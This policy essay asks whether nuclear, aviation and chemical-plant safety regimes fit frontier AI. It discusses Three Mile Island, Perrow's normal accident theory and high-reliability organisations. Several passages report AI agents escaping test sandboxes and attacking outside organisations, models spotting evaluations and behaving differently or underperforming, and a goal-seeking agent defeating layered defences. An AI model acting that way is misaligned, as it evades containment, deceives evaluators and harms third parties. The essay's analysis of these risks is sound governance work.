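# What nuclear plants, aviation and chemical plants can and cannot tell us about the risks of advanced AI

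## What the comparison claims and who makes it

Some engineers, executives and regulators hold up nuclear power, commercial aviation and chemical manufacturing as examples of how to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A single accident in any of these industries can kill many people, so governments regulate them closely. A company needs a licence before it runs a reactor, and a regulator must approve the design of a new type of airliner before it carries paying passengers. People who compare AI to these industries want some version of these rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Whether the comparison supports that demand depends on which features AI shares with these industries.

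### The vocabulary

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, however unlikely that harm is, so the fuel in a reactor core is a hazard even when the plant is running normally. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a plant can contain a severe hazard and still have a small risk. Engineers also use the term "socio-technical system" for a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that run it. In aviation, this includes the mechanics who sign off aircraft as well as the aircraft themselves.

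Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as writing and running code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers look for misalignment and dangerous skills with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually run before release. They often run these tests in a sandbox, a software container meant to keep the model away from outside computers.

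Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that one failure alone does not cause a disaster. Suppose a plant has two barriers and each fails once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in ten thousand demands. But if one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a flood that reaches every backup generator, they fail together a little more than once in a thousand demands, roughly ten times as often. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. Two monitoring programs built on the same AI model could have the same weakness, since whatever gets past one may well get past the other.

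### Who draws the comparison

The most prominent recent advocate is David Robinson, who left OpenAI and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but he thinks this approach fails once the errors become dangerous. Over the summer, AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

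Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and airports. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The passengers survive because other safeguards catch the mistake. He said AI companies do not have that kind of infrastructure yet, and that governments could make it an expectation. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he also compares misalignment incidents to a nuclear meltdown and holds that a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown. This comparison addresses only severity. Assessing the risk would also require an estimate of likelihood, which is much harder to obtain.

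Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the more detailed proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He thinks the best analogy, "at least at the current stage", is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which modern economies need and which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He would model AI regulation on bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body under government inspection, would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block the release of a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in these four areas, and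 Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism in the use of this power.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, calls such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kahn reports that Sacks predicts queues for approval, a handicap against China and rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object because they regard AI as a normal technology, for which they think licensing is the wrong tool.

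Sacks's objection is mostly about the burden of oversight, and it would apply even if AI were exactly like an airliner. Support for the comparison can also change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, according to Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). By October 2026, he was asking for a "lighter touch" and wanted the world to accept some bad outcomes from AI for its benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*.

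### The form of the argument

The argument is that AI shares certain features with reactors or aircraft, and that because those features justified strict oversight of reactors and aircraft, they also justify strict oversight of AI.

The comparison can fail in several ways. The similarity may be superficial. A reactor could cause a catastrophe, and a frontier model may be able to as well, but the two catastrophes would happen in quite different ways. The shared feature may not be what justified the old rules, or those rules may have achieved less than people think. AI may also have some further feature, absent from reactors, that defeats a measure that works well for them. And strict oversight does not necessarily require a new agency. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times that AI companies already fall under longstanding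 laws, including product liability. Someone could accept the whole comparison and still conclude that the first job is to enforce those laws.

People use the comparison for three different purposes, which causes a good deal of confusion. One is to explain how accidents arise. For this, the two systems have to be alike in how their parts connect, what their operators can see, and how the organisation treats warnings. It hardly matters that one contains uranium and the other software. Robinson's tired mechanic is an explanation of this kind, and it applies to AI if a single mistake at an AI company can also pass through every later check.

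Using the comparison to estimate how likely accidents are is far more demanding. An analyst needs either a long operating record for the same system or measured failure rates for its parts, and in both cases a reason to think the future system will resemble the past one. An airliner type can fly for decades with much the same design, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. Nobody can apply the accident rate of reactors to AI, however similar their structure.

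Using the comparison to choose a form of oversight requires that regulators have similar means of control: an operator they can identify, a product they can examine, a test whose result predicts later behaviour, and the power to intervene in time. Regulators' control over AI is much stronger during training than after it. Klyman and Piliero point out that training an advanced model takes specialised chips, and that few actors have enough of them, so a regulator could find the companies that train the largest models. Amodei's computing threshold relies on the same fact. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it, and in 2024, when Klyman and Piliero wrote, many models just one generation behind the leading ones were free to download.

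The comparison can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. Reactor accidents could still teach us something about how an AI disaster might unfold, even if a critic shows that nobody can calculate its probability. An advocate who shows that AI companies lack redundancy has found a weakness, but still has to show that an agency like the FAA would fix it.

### Reactors, bombs and the academic literature

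People often conflate two comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, one with bombs and one with reactors. Bombs do damage when they work as intended, so policy on them is about who may have them, whereas reactors do damage when they malfunction, so policy on them is about how to design and run them. Civil and military nuclear technology are also fairly easy to tell apart. Klyman and Piliero note that a power plant can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, the two steps specific to bomb-making. They find no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent without any change of "mode".

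Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. Several of the differences they list, such as the number of firms involved and the lead that private companies have over governments, weaken the comparison with bombs much more than the comparison with reactors. Private companies build airliners and run many reactors, and regulators manage to oversee both. The ease of copying AI, by contrast, is a problem for both comparisons. Amodei also distinguishes civilian technology from weapons when he says that AI may later look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that harsher measures might then be necessary.

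Most scholarship comparing AI with nuclear technology has concentrated on weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web with pairs of keywords such as "arms control" and "artificial intelligence", screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations for AI. She excluded works that only proposed extending existing international law to particular uses of AI.

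Hatz sorted the 43 into four groups by the problem they address:

- the early development of a transformative technology, for example the physicists' attempts at secrecy before 1945 and the failed plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy;
- international security and strategy, including proposals to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI;
- international institutions and agreements, where many authors discuss an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and most stress its limits;
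- domestic safety regulation.

Only the last group deals with civil safety, and Hatz describes it as relatively new and quite optimistic. Writers in this group study the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA, the reporting of incidents and near misses, and the special liability rules for nuclear operators. Some of them recommend "affirmative safety", which requires the developer to show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance, so that the regulator does not have to prove danger.

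Her main finding is that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new situation and say where it differs. It also supplies warnings, and the differences from AI can be informative too. For example, a successful nuclear policy might fail for AI because inspectors cannot count software as they count fuel. Nuclear history also gives radical proposals a precedent, because governments once seriously discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body.

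All this seems right, but it supports the argument for strict oversight less than it may appear to. Hatz says that transferring a policy directly from one domain to another requires a closer similarity than these looser uses do, and "regulate AI like aviation" is a direct transfer, or close to one. Her selection rules also favour authors who think we can learn from nuclear history, so the number of works is weak evidence that the comparison is sound. She also repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early attempts at international control, that nuclear history is a sample of one.

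### Five properties to compare

For the civil industries, the useful question is how they resemble advanced AI. Five properties matter most: what causes the damage and how far it reaches, how the parts interact, how much time there is to intervene, what evidence of safety anyone can obtain, and whether the system is passive or pursues goals.

A reactor accident does damage through radioactive material, which the wind can carry across borders. A chemical plant accident may release a cloud of toxic gas, and an airliner crash mostly kills the people aboard. These hazards are physical, so engineers can measure them, put walls around them or move them away from towns. A frontier model contains no such physical hazard and instead does harm through other people's computers, or through a person who follows its instructions. Robinson mentions power and water supplies as possible targets. Distance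 offers no protection, and nobody has established an upper limit on the damage, as one can at least roughly for a full aircraft.

Whether extra safeguards help depends on how the parts of a system interact. The mechanic's error is a simple case because it goes through a known series of checks, and a later check can stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his theory of normal accidents that in some systems small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. An AI company running many agents at once that share tools and exchange messages is plausibly somewhat like this, though how much is an empirical question.

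Time to intervene is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the point at which nobody can stop it. An AI agent can take many actions before a person reads the log, so a human supervisor may provide less protection than the written plan suggests. Amodei's complaint that legislation moves slowly while AI moves fast is about a different problem. A technology could fail slowly, with hours of warning each time, and still change too much every few months for regulators to keep up.

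Aviation's evidence of safety comes largely from an enormous number of flights. Reactors have far fewer years of operation and very few severe accidents, so their engineers rely more on calculation. AI developers depend on evaluations, and The Straits Times reports Robinson's warning that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and might behave differently afterwards. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Amodei's proposal, because certification works for a wing only if the wing bends in the air as it did in the test rig. Tests of what a model *can* do, in biology or hacking, are probably less affected than tests of what it *will* do, although a model that recognised a test could underperform on the first kind too.

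The older industries have no good counterpart to an AI system's pursuit of goals. Reactor fuel does not look for a way out of its containment. Robinson worries that developers are training AI systems that are very good at breaking out of sandboxes, and that this ability may outgrow the developers' ability to contain them. Defence in depth relies on the layers failing for unrelated reasons. A system that tries one route after another until it gets through can combine several unrelated weaknesses into a single path, so multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers no longer gives the chance that both will fail. Older industries do face saboteurs and hijackers, and guard against them with security measures that run alongside ordinary accident prevention. But those opponents are people attacking the plant or aircraft, whereas a misaligned agent would be the very thing the barriers were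 meant to contain.

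## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents from a single case. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost so much cooling water that part of its core melted. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and Perrow wrote a paper for it about the organisations involved. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the morning almost second by second, including what the operators could and could not see from the control room. What they could see is central to the theory, because Perrow thought that the operators of such a plant will sometimes be unable to tell what is happening until it is too late.

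### The accident

Pumps drove water through the reactor core and round a closed loop under high pressure. In the steam generators, this hot water boiled a separate supply, called feedwater, and the steam drove a turbine. A cushion of steam at the top of a tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure in the loop steady. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which was a good guide as long as there was no steam elsewhere in the loop.

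That night a maintenance crew was clearing clogged resin from a machine that purifies the feedwater. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that controlled the machine's valves, as it had at least twice before. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps began to stop, and within two seconds the turbine shut down. Since nothing was carrying the heat away, the reactor's water expanded and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. So far the plant had behaved as its designers intended, but the core still needed cooling because the decaying material in it was producing about 6 per cent of the core's former heat.

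Three emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, and an operator saw them running. A closed valve on each line was blocking the water, but he missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them.

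A worse problem had already begun thirteen seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel depended on the electrical signal to the valve, not on its position. When the light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, the operators assumed that the valve had shut. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and in the first 100 minutes more than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped, mostly through this valve.

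After two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection system, two large pumps that poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. This was the right response to a leak, but the operators did not know they had one. They could see the pressurizer filling up, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the plant. About two and a half minutes after the pumps came on, Edward Frederick, the other operator, shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

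The water around the core had begun to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose even though the reactor was losing water, and the operators responded by draining off more.

The operators had other clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe leading away from it reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking for weeks, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, was used to readings close to 200. He remembered seeing about 230 that morning and put it down to the steam that had escaped when the valve first opened. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. It was one of more than 100 alarms, and the printer that logged them eventually fell more than an hour and a half behind. "I would have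 liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust told the commission. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was equally puzzled, because he had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low.

Shortly after 5 a.m. the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently, because they were now pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared that the pumps or pipes would break, so they turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. On a conference call at around six, a representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, asked whether anyone had shut the block valve, a backup that could close off the same pipe. The operators shut it at 6:22. It is still unclear whether his question prompted them. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested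 closing the valve, and that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try.

Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the operators did not turn the injection system back up for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the 12-foot core was above the water. Nobody could yet examine the core, so the commission could only report estimates of the damage. A study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggested that between none and a few tons of the fuel might have become liquid by dissolving in molten metal from the fuel rods, but analysts at Argonne National Laboratory thought this unlikely. The NRC now says that about half the core melted. Very little of the most worrying material, radioactive iodine, escaped. The commission put the release at 13 to 17 curies, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling loop.

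### Complexity and coupling

The commission criticized nearly everyone, but the operators most of all. It concluded that the core would have survived, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection system alone. Babcock & Wilcox went further and argued that the event would have been trivial if they had followed procedure.

Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, thought that blaming the operators was unfair and missed the real cause. They had to decide whether to cut the injection before they could know what kind of accident they were in, and some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts shared their fear of overfilling the system. Such a decision becomes an "error" only once someone has worked out what was happening. Operators who break the rules without consequence never appear in the statistics. Perrow also pointed out that owners have an interest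 in how people classify an accident. If a single part or person failed, the owner can fix the part or retrain the person and carry on, but if the system itself is at fault, the owner has to admit that it will happen again.

Charles Perrow called the Three Mile Island accident "normal" because he thought such accidents come from the way the system is built, so that even a well-run plant with good equipment will eventually have one. He did not mean that they are frequent.

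Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) turned this into a general theory with two variables. The first is how the parts of a system interact. Interactions are linear when they follow the expected sequence of production or are easy to see. If a conveyor belt stops, the workers further down the line run out of parts, and everyone knows why. Interactions are complex when they follow unplanned or unexpected sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. This tends to happen when one part does several jobs, or when operators have to rely on indirect measurements. The pressurizer had both problems. It controlled the pressure, and operators also relied on it to judge how much water was in the reactor, but the boiling that uncovered the core made that indication misleading.

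The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of parts. Staff testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, but no designer can check them all.

The other variable is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. In a loosely coupled one, people can wait, change the order of the work or find a substitute for whatever has broken. Babcock & Wilcox's reactors were tightly coupled even by nuclear standards. Perrow notes that their steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other companies' designs.

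A system that is both complex and tightly coupled is the dangerous kind, because a disturbance spreads before anyone can work out what it is. Perrow reserved the term "system accident", or normal accident, for cases in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He contrasted these with component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to the next in an expected sequence, and he accepted that most accidents are of this ordinary sort. He then placed a range of systems on a chart, some of which appear here:

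| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, mines |

A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can stop the water once the wall fails, but engineers understand what a breach would do. Universities have complex interactions, because teaching, research and administration affect one another in unexpected ways, but they can usually take a term to fix a problem.

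### Safety devices, management and policy

Perrow thought that adding safety devices, the usual response to an accident, often makes a complex system more dangerous, because each device is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. The water at Three Mile Island escaped through a valve meant to protect the loop from excess pressure. The plant also had a backup system for returning water to the reactor, but the supervisor did not trust it, because it might leak. Perrow's book describes a clearer case, the Fermi reactor near Detroit, whose designers had added metal plates at a late stage as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

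These cases show that a safety device can cause an accident, but not that such devices cause more accidents than they prevent. Three Mile Island is poor evidence for the second claim, because the automatic injection system would have saved the core if the operators had left it running, and the plant's barriers held back almost all of the iodine.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite forms of management. When interactions are complex, the people closest to the equipment are best placed to work out what is wrong, and they need the freedom to act. When coupling is tight, an improvised move in one part of the plant can upset another part within minutes, so operators have to follow central orders and practised procedures. A plant with both properties needs both kinds of management at once. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book on an Ohio University website,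 says this conflict has no ready solution.

The changes to the injection rule are a good example. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the injection system running, which would have been the right instruction at Three Mile Island. Perrow reports that following the new rule proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and that the instructions then moved back towards the old ones. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, dispute his claim that no organisation can combine central discipline with local judgement.

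Perrow sorted technologies by weighing each one's potential for catastrophe against what society would lose by giving it up. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power rather than just regulate them better. He would have restricted some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have spliced together). He would have tolerated chemical plants, aircraft, mines and cars, and tried to improve them.

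Reactors, chemical plants and aircraft are all in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, yet he wanted to abandon only the reactors. What to do about a technology depends not only on its complexity and coupling but also on how bad the worst accident would be and what the alternatives cost. Perrow did not recommend strict oversight for the worst technologies, because by his theory even a plant with excellent inspectors will eventually have a system accident. This makes it hard to use the theory to support nuclear-style safeguards for AI. David Robinson wants AI companies to copy the redundancy of nuclear plants, but Perrow thought that redundancy was part of the problem.

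### Does Three Mile Island fit the theory?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has been one of Perrow's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) argues that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are too vague to identify which ones, and that it has little relevance for policy. He also argues that some important parts of it are wrong, and that then-recent attempts to bring in interest groups and power replaced the theory instead of extending it.

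Perrow's own writing supports the charge of vagueness. His 1981 article used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as though they meant the same thing, and he didn't treat them as separate variables until the book. He also predicted about sixteen more "serious accidents or near accidents" at American nuclear plants in the next five years, without saying precisely what would count as a near accident. In a footnote to his chart, he admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it had system accidents. If so, the chart cannot be evidence that complexity and coupling cause such accidents.

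The objection that the theory covers few accidents is weaker. Perrow agreed that system accidents are rare, and a rare type of accident still deserves attention if it can kill thousands of people. The charge about policy seems wrong as stated, since "abandon nuclear power" is a policy. But Hopkins can fairly say that the theory offers little help to a regulator whose government has already decided to keep its reactors.

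A more serious challenge concerns the theory's main example. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident and that management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, are enough to explain it. Earlier warnings support his argument. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the injection system, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent power, and its staff closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in a memo that the same accident at full power might well have uncovered the core.

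Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wanted to warn every plant that had this equipment. According to Perrow, their proposal went to the customer service division and stayed there for months. An engineer finally ran into the manager responsible at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant. Separately, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility considering buying a similar reactor, had described much the same sequence of events. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had his analysis, but neither passed it on to the plants.

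Several people had anticipated this accident in some detail, although a normal accident is supposed to be one that nobody anticipated. The President's Commission also notes that a 1974 government safety study had found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated. The failures also interacted in a simpler way than it first appears. The commission judged that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, apart from adding to the confusion. The core melted because a valve stuck, a light misled the operators, and they then turned down the injection.

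Perrow had already answered part of this in 1981. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. No one can tell which warnings mattered until after an accident. Perrow also described a dilemma about sharing warnings. Plants are only loosely coupled to one another, so warnings don't spread between them the way trouble spreads within a tightly coupled plant. But if every company passed everything on to every other, staff would get more messages than they could handle. The industry soon founded its own body to share such lessons.

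This is a good explanation of why the warnings failed, but it is the kind Hopkins favours, based on how organisations handle information. His argument about Three Mile Island seems stronger than Perrow's. Even so, the misleading water level in the pressurizer is an example of what Perrow meant by a complex interaction, and it would have occurred however well the company had handled its memos.

### The engineers' objection

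In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), writing as both engineers and organisational researchers, accept that complexity and tight coupling make a design more dangerous. But they argue that systems in the same industry can differ in both, because engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled to make each design. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited the interactions between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Perrow's own figures support this objection, since a reactor whose steam generators boil dry in two minutes should not occupy the same place on his chart as one that gives its operators half an hour.

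Leveson and colleagues also think that both Perrow and his opponents in high-reliability research confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which was expected. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked correctly, but the designers had made a mistake in how they put them together.

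The same can happen with people. Before a ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, different people made decisions about the design of the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. Each decision could look sensible on its own, but nobody could see how they would combine.

Perrow could fairly reply that the Mars lander is no counterexample, because he always counted design errors among the failures that make up a normal accident. But the distinction between design errors and random part failures still weakens his case against safety devices. Redundancy works well against random failures and badly against design errors, because the backup usually shares the same flaw. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts, and many of these changes reduce complexity. Perrow was right that adding backups has limits, but it does not follow that accidents are inevitable.

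Leveson and colleagues also make a weaker objection. They say that if Perrow were right, the systems he considered most dangerous would have the most accidents, whereas airliners have very few and mines have many. But they count refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow considered fairly safe, although he listed chemical plants separately among the dangerous systems. His theory is also only about system accidents, so a mine can kill many people through ordinary rockfalls without contradicting it. However, this defence requires someone to decide which accidents were system accidents, and the definitions are too loose to ensure that two investigators would agree.

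### Measuring complexity in refineries and software

Frederick Wolf tried to test the theory quantitatively in a series of studies that includes *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* describes the method Wolf used in 2000. Wolf modelled a refinery as processing units joined by pipes, with nodes where pipes and units connect and where operators monitor and control variables such as flow and pressure. From the number of units, pipes and nodes, and knowledge of the refining process, he calculated an index of complexity, which represented the largest number of different states the refinery could be in. This number grows very quickly as parts are added. A plant with only 20 valves, each either open or shut, has 2²⁰ possible states, just over a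 million.

Wolf found that highly complex, tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. Perrow's theory predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that a complex refinery has more pipes and joints, and so more leaks, even if every leak is an ordinary component failure. To test Perrow's claim properly, researchers would have to check whether complex refineries have more accidents caused by *unexpected interactions*, and they cannot tell that from a count of releases.

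Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997 and included each refinery's available resources in the analysis. He found a statistically significant relationship between available resources and accidental releases (p = .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong in about one in a hundred such samples). He suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, this supports Perrow's critics at least as much as it supports Perrow, because managers can change a budget, and technology does not make the accidents that result from one inevitable.

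*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a paper on a sample of the same size from the same years, reports that a refinery's capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with its releases or injury rate. This could be because safety equipment does not help, as Perrow's readers may conclude, or because refineries with bad records spend more in response, which would hide any benefit.

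Sammarco, a mining-safety researcher for the US government, tested whether engineers could measure Perrow's kind of complexity in software. He had 32 people operate both a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures of the software's structure correlated with their ratings. Nobody had an accident, so we can't infer anything about accident rates from the experiment. The results do suggest that engineers can detect some of this complexity from the requirements, before the system is built.

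The evidence supports complexity and coupling as things to look for in a dangerous system, but not the stronger claim that they make a catastrophe inevitable. A Norwegian review, SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, treats the theory in roughly this way. It applies five theories, including Perrow's, to the same two accidents, a train collision and an offshore gas blow-out, and applies a sixth to the blow-out alone.

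### The first applications to AI

In the 1999 edition of his book, Perrow wrote that his idea had spread to many areas he had never considered, and he named software as a neglected one. Researchers studying AI took it up about two decades later. In an early example, *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas argued that even AI with a narrow purpose often works in opaque, tightly coupled networks and under competitive conditions, so errors can spread quickly and people may not notice them in time. Maas accepted Perrow's view that large accidents are inevitable in such systems, but he did not conclude that society should abandon the worst of them. He used the theory to derive advice on how to deploy AI more safely. His emphasis on narrow applications is now out of date, because thousands of products can run on the same frontier model and so share a common cause of failure.

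Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined Perrow's theory with high-reliability research and added a way of rating the special risks of more intelligent systems. They mainly took from Perrow the practice of examining the properties of the whole system instead of searching for one root cause. That remains useful, but the AI systems of 2021 mostly produced classifications, recommendations or text for somebody else to act on. AI agents now take the action themselves, and there may be no person in between to notice a problem.

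Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, stayed closest to Perrow. They thought that AI systems were already highly complex, that they would become tightly coupled as different algorithms began to interact directly, and that a normal accident would then eventually happen. The tight coupling they predicted already exists, since companies now run many agents that exchange messages and share tools. Whether the agents' attacks in summer 2026 were a normal accident in Perrow's sense depends partly on whether anyone foresaw them.

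The objection of Leveson and colleagues applies to all three papers. Like "nuclear power", "AI" has no single place on Perrow's chart. A model is loosely coupled if a person reads its answers before doing anything, however hard its inner workings are to understand. Hundreds of copies of that model that share passwords and act on one another's messages are tightly coupled. Developers can loosen the coupling by giving each copy separate and limited access, or by making it wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. That would make the copies slower, and Leveson and colleagues note that inefficiency is an important reason engineers do not make everything loosely coupled.

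## Aircraft carriers, Challenger and AI companies: can organisations prevent such accidents?

Perrow thought that no organisation could hold its operators to central orders and also leave them free to improvise. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, described organisations that seemed to do both. They chose three that ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents: American air traffic control, the electricity grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The group also studied the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations and argued that the right habits can prevent the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

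### On the flight deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, considered the carriers the most extreme of their three cases. They followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise* from training off California to the South China Sea and talked to sailors of every rank. Aircraft landed on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and running engines. Half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months. No manual explained how all the jobs fitted together. One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the model deck that crews use for planning, and jammed it so badly that clearing a real deck would have meant pushing a plane over the side.

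A carrier formally has a steep hierarchy. But events on deck move too fast for sailors to consult their superiors, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has a duty to stop flight operations if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. Officers plan the next day's flying by arguing with one another, and appeal to a superior only when they are stuck. This looks very much like the combination of central and local control that Perrow thought impossible.

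The crew also check one another constantly. A landing aircraft catches a cable, and four engines control how hard the cables pull. Sailors must set each engine for the plane's weight and speed. Different teams set the engines in different compartments, so one team's mistake does not spread to the others, and as many as a dozen people listen in on the settings. By April 1987, the *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 of these landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. But the Navy did not record a wrong setting if somebody corrected it in time, so nobody knows how much of this record came from careful work and how much from the cross-checks.

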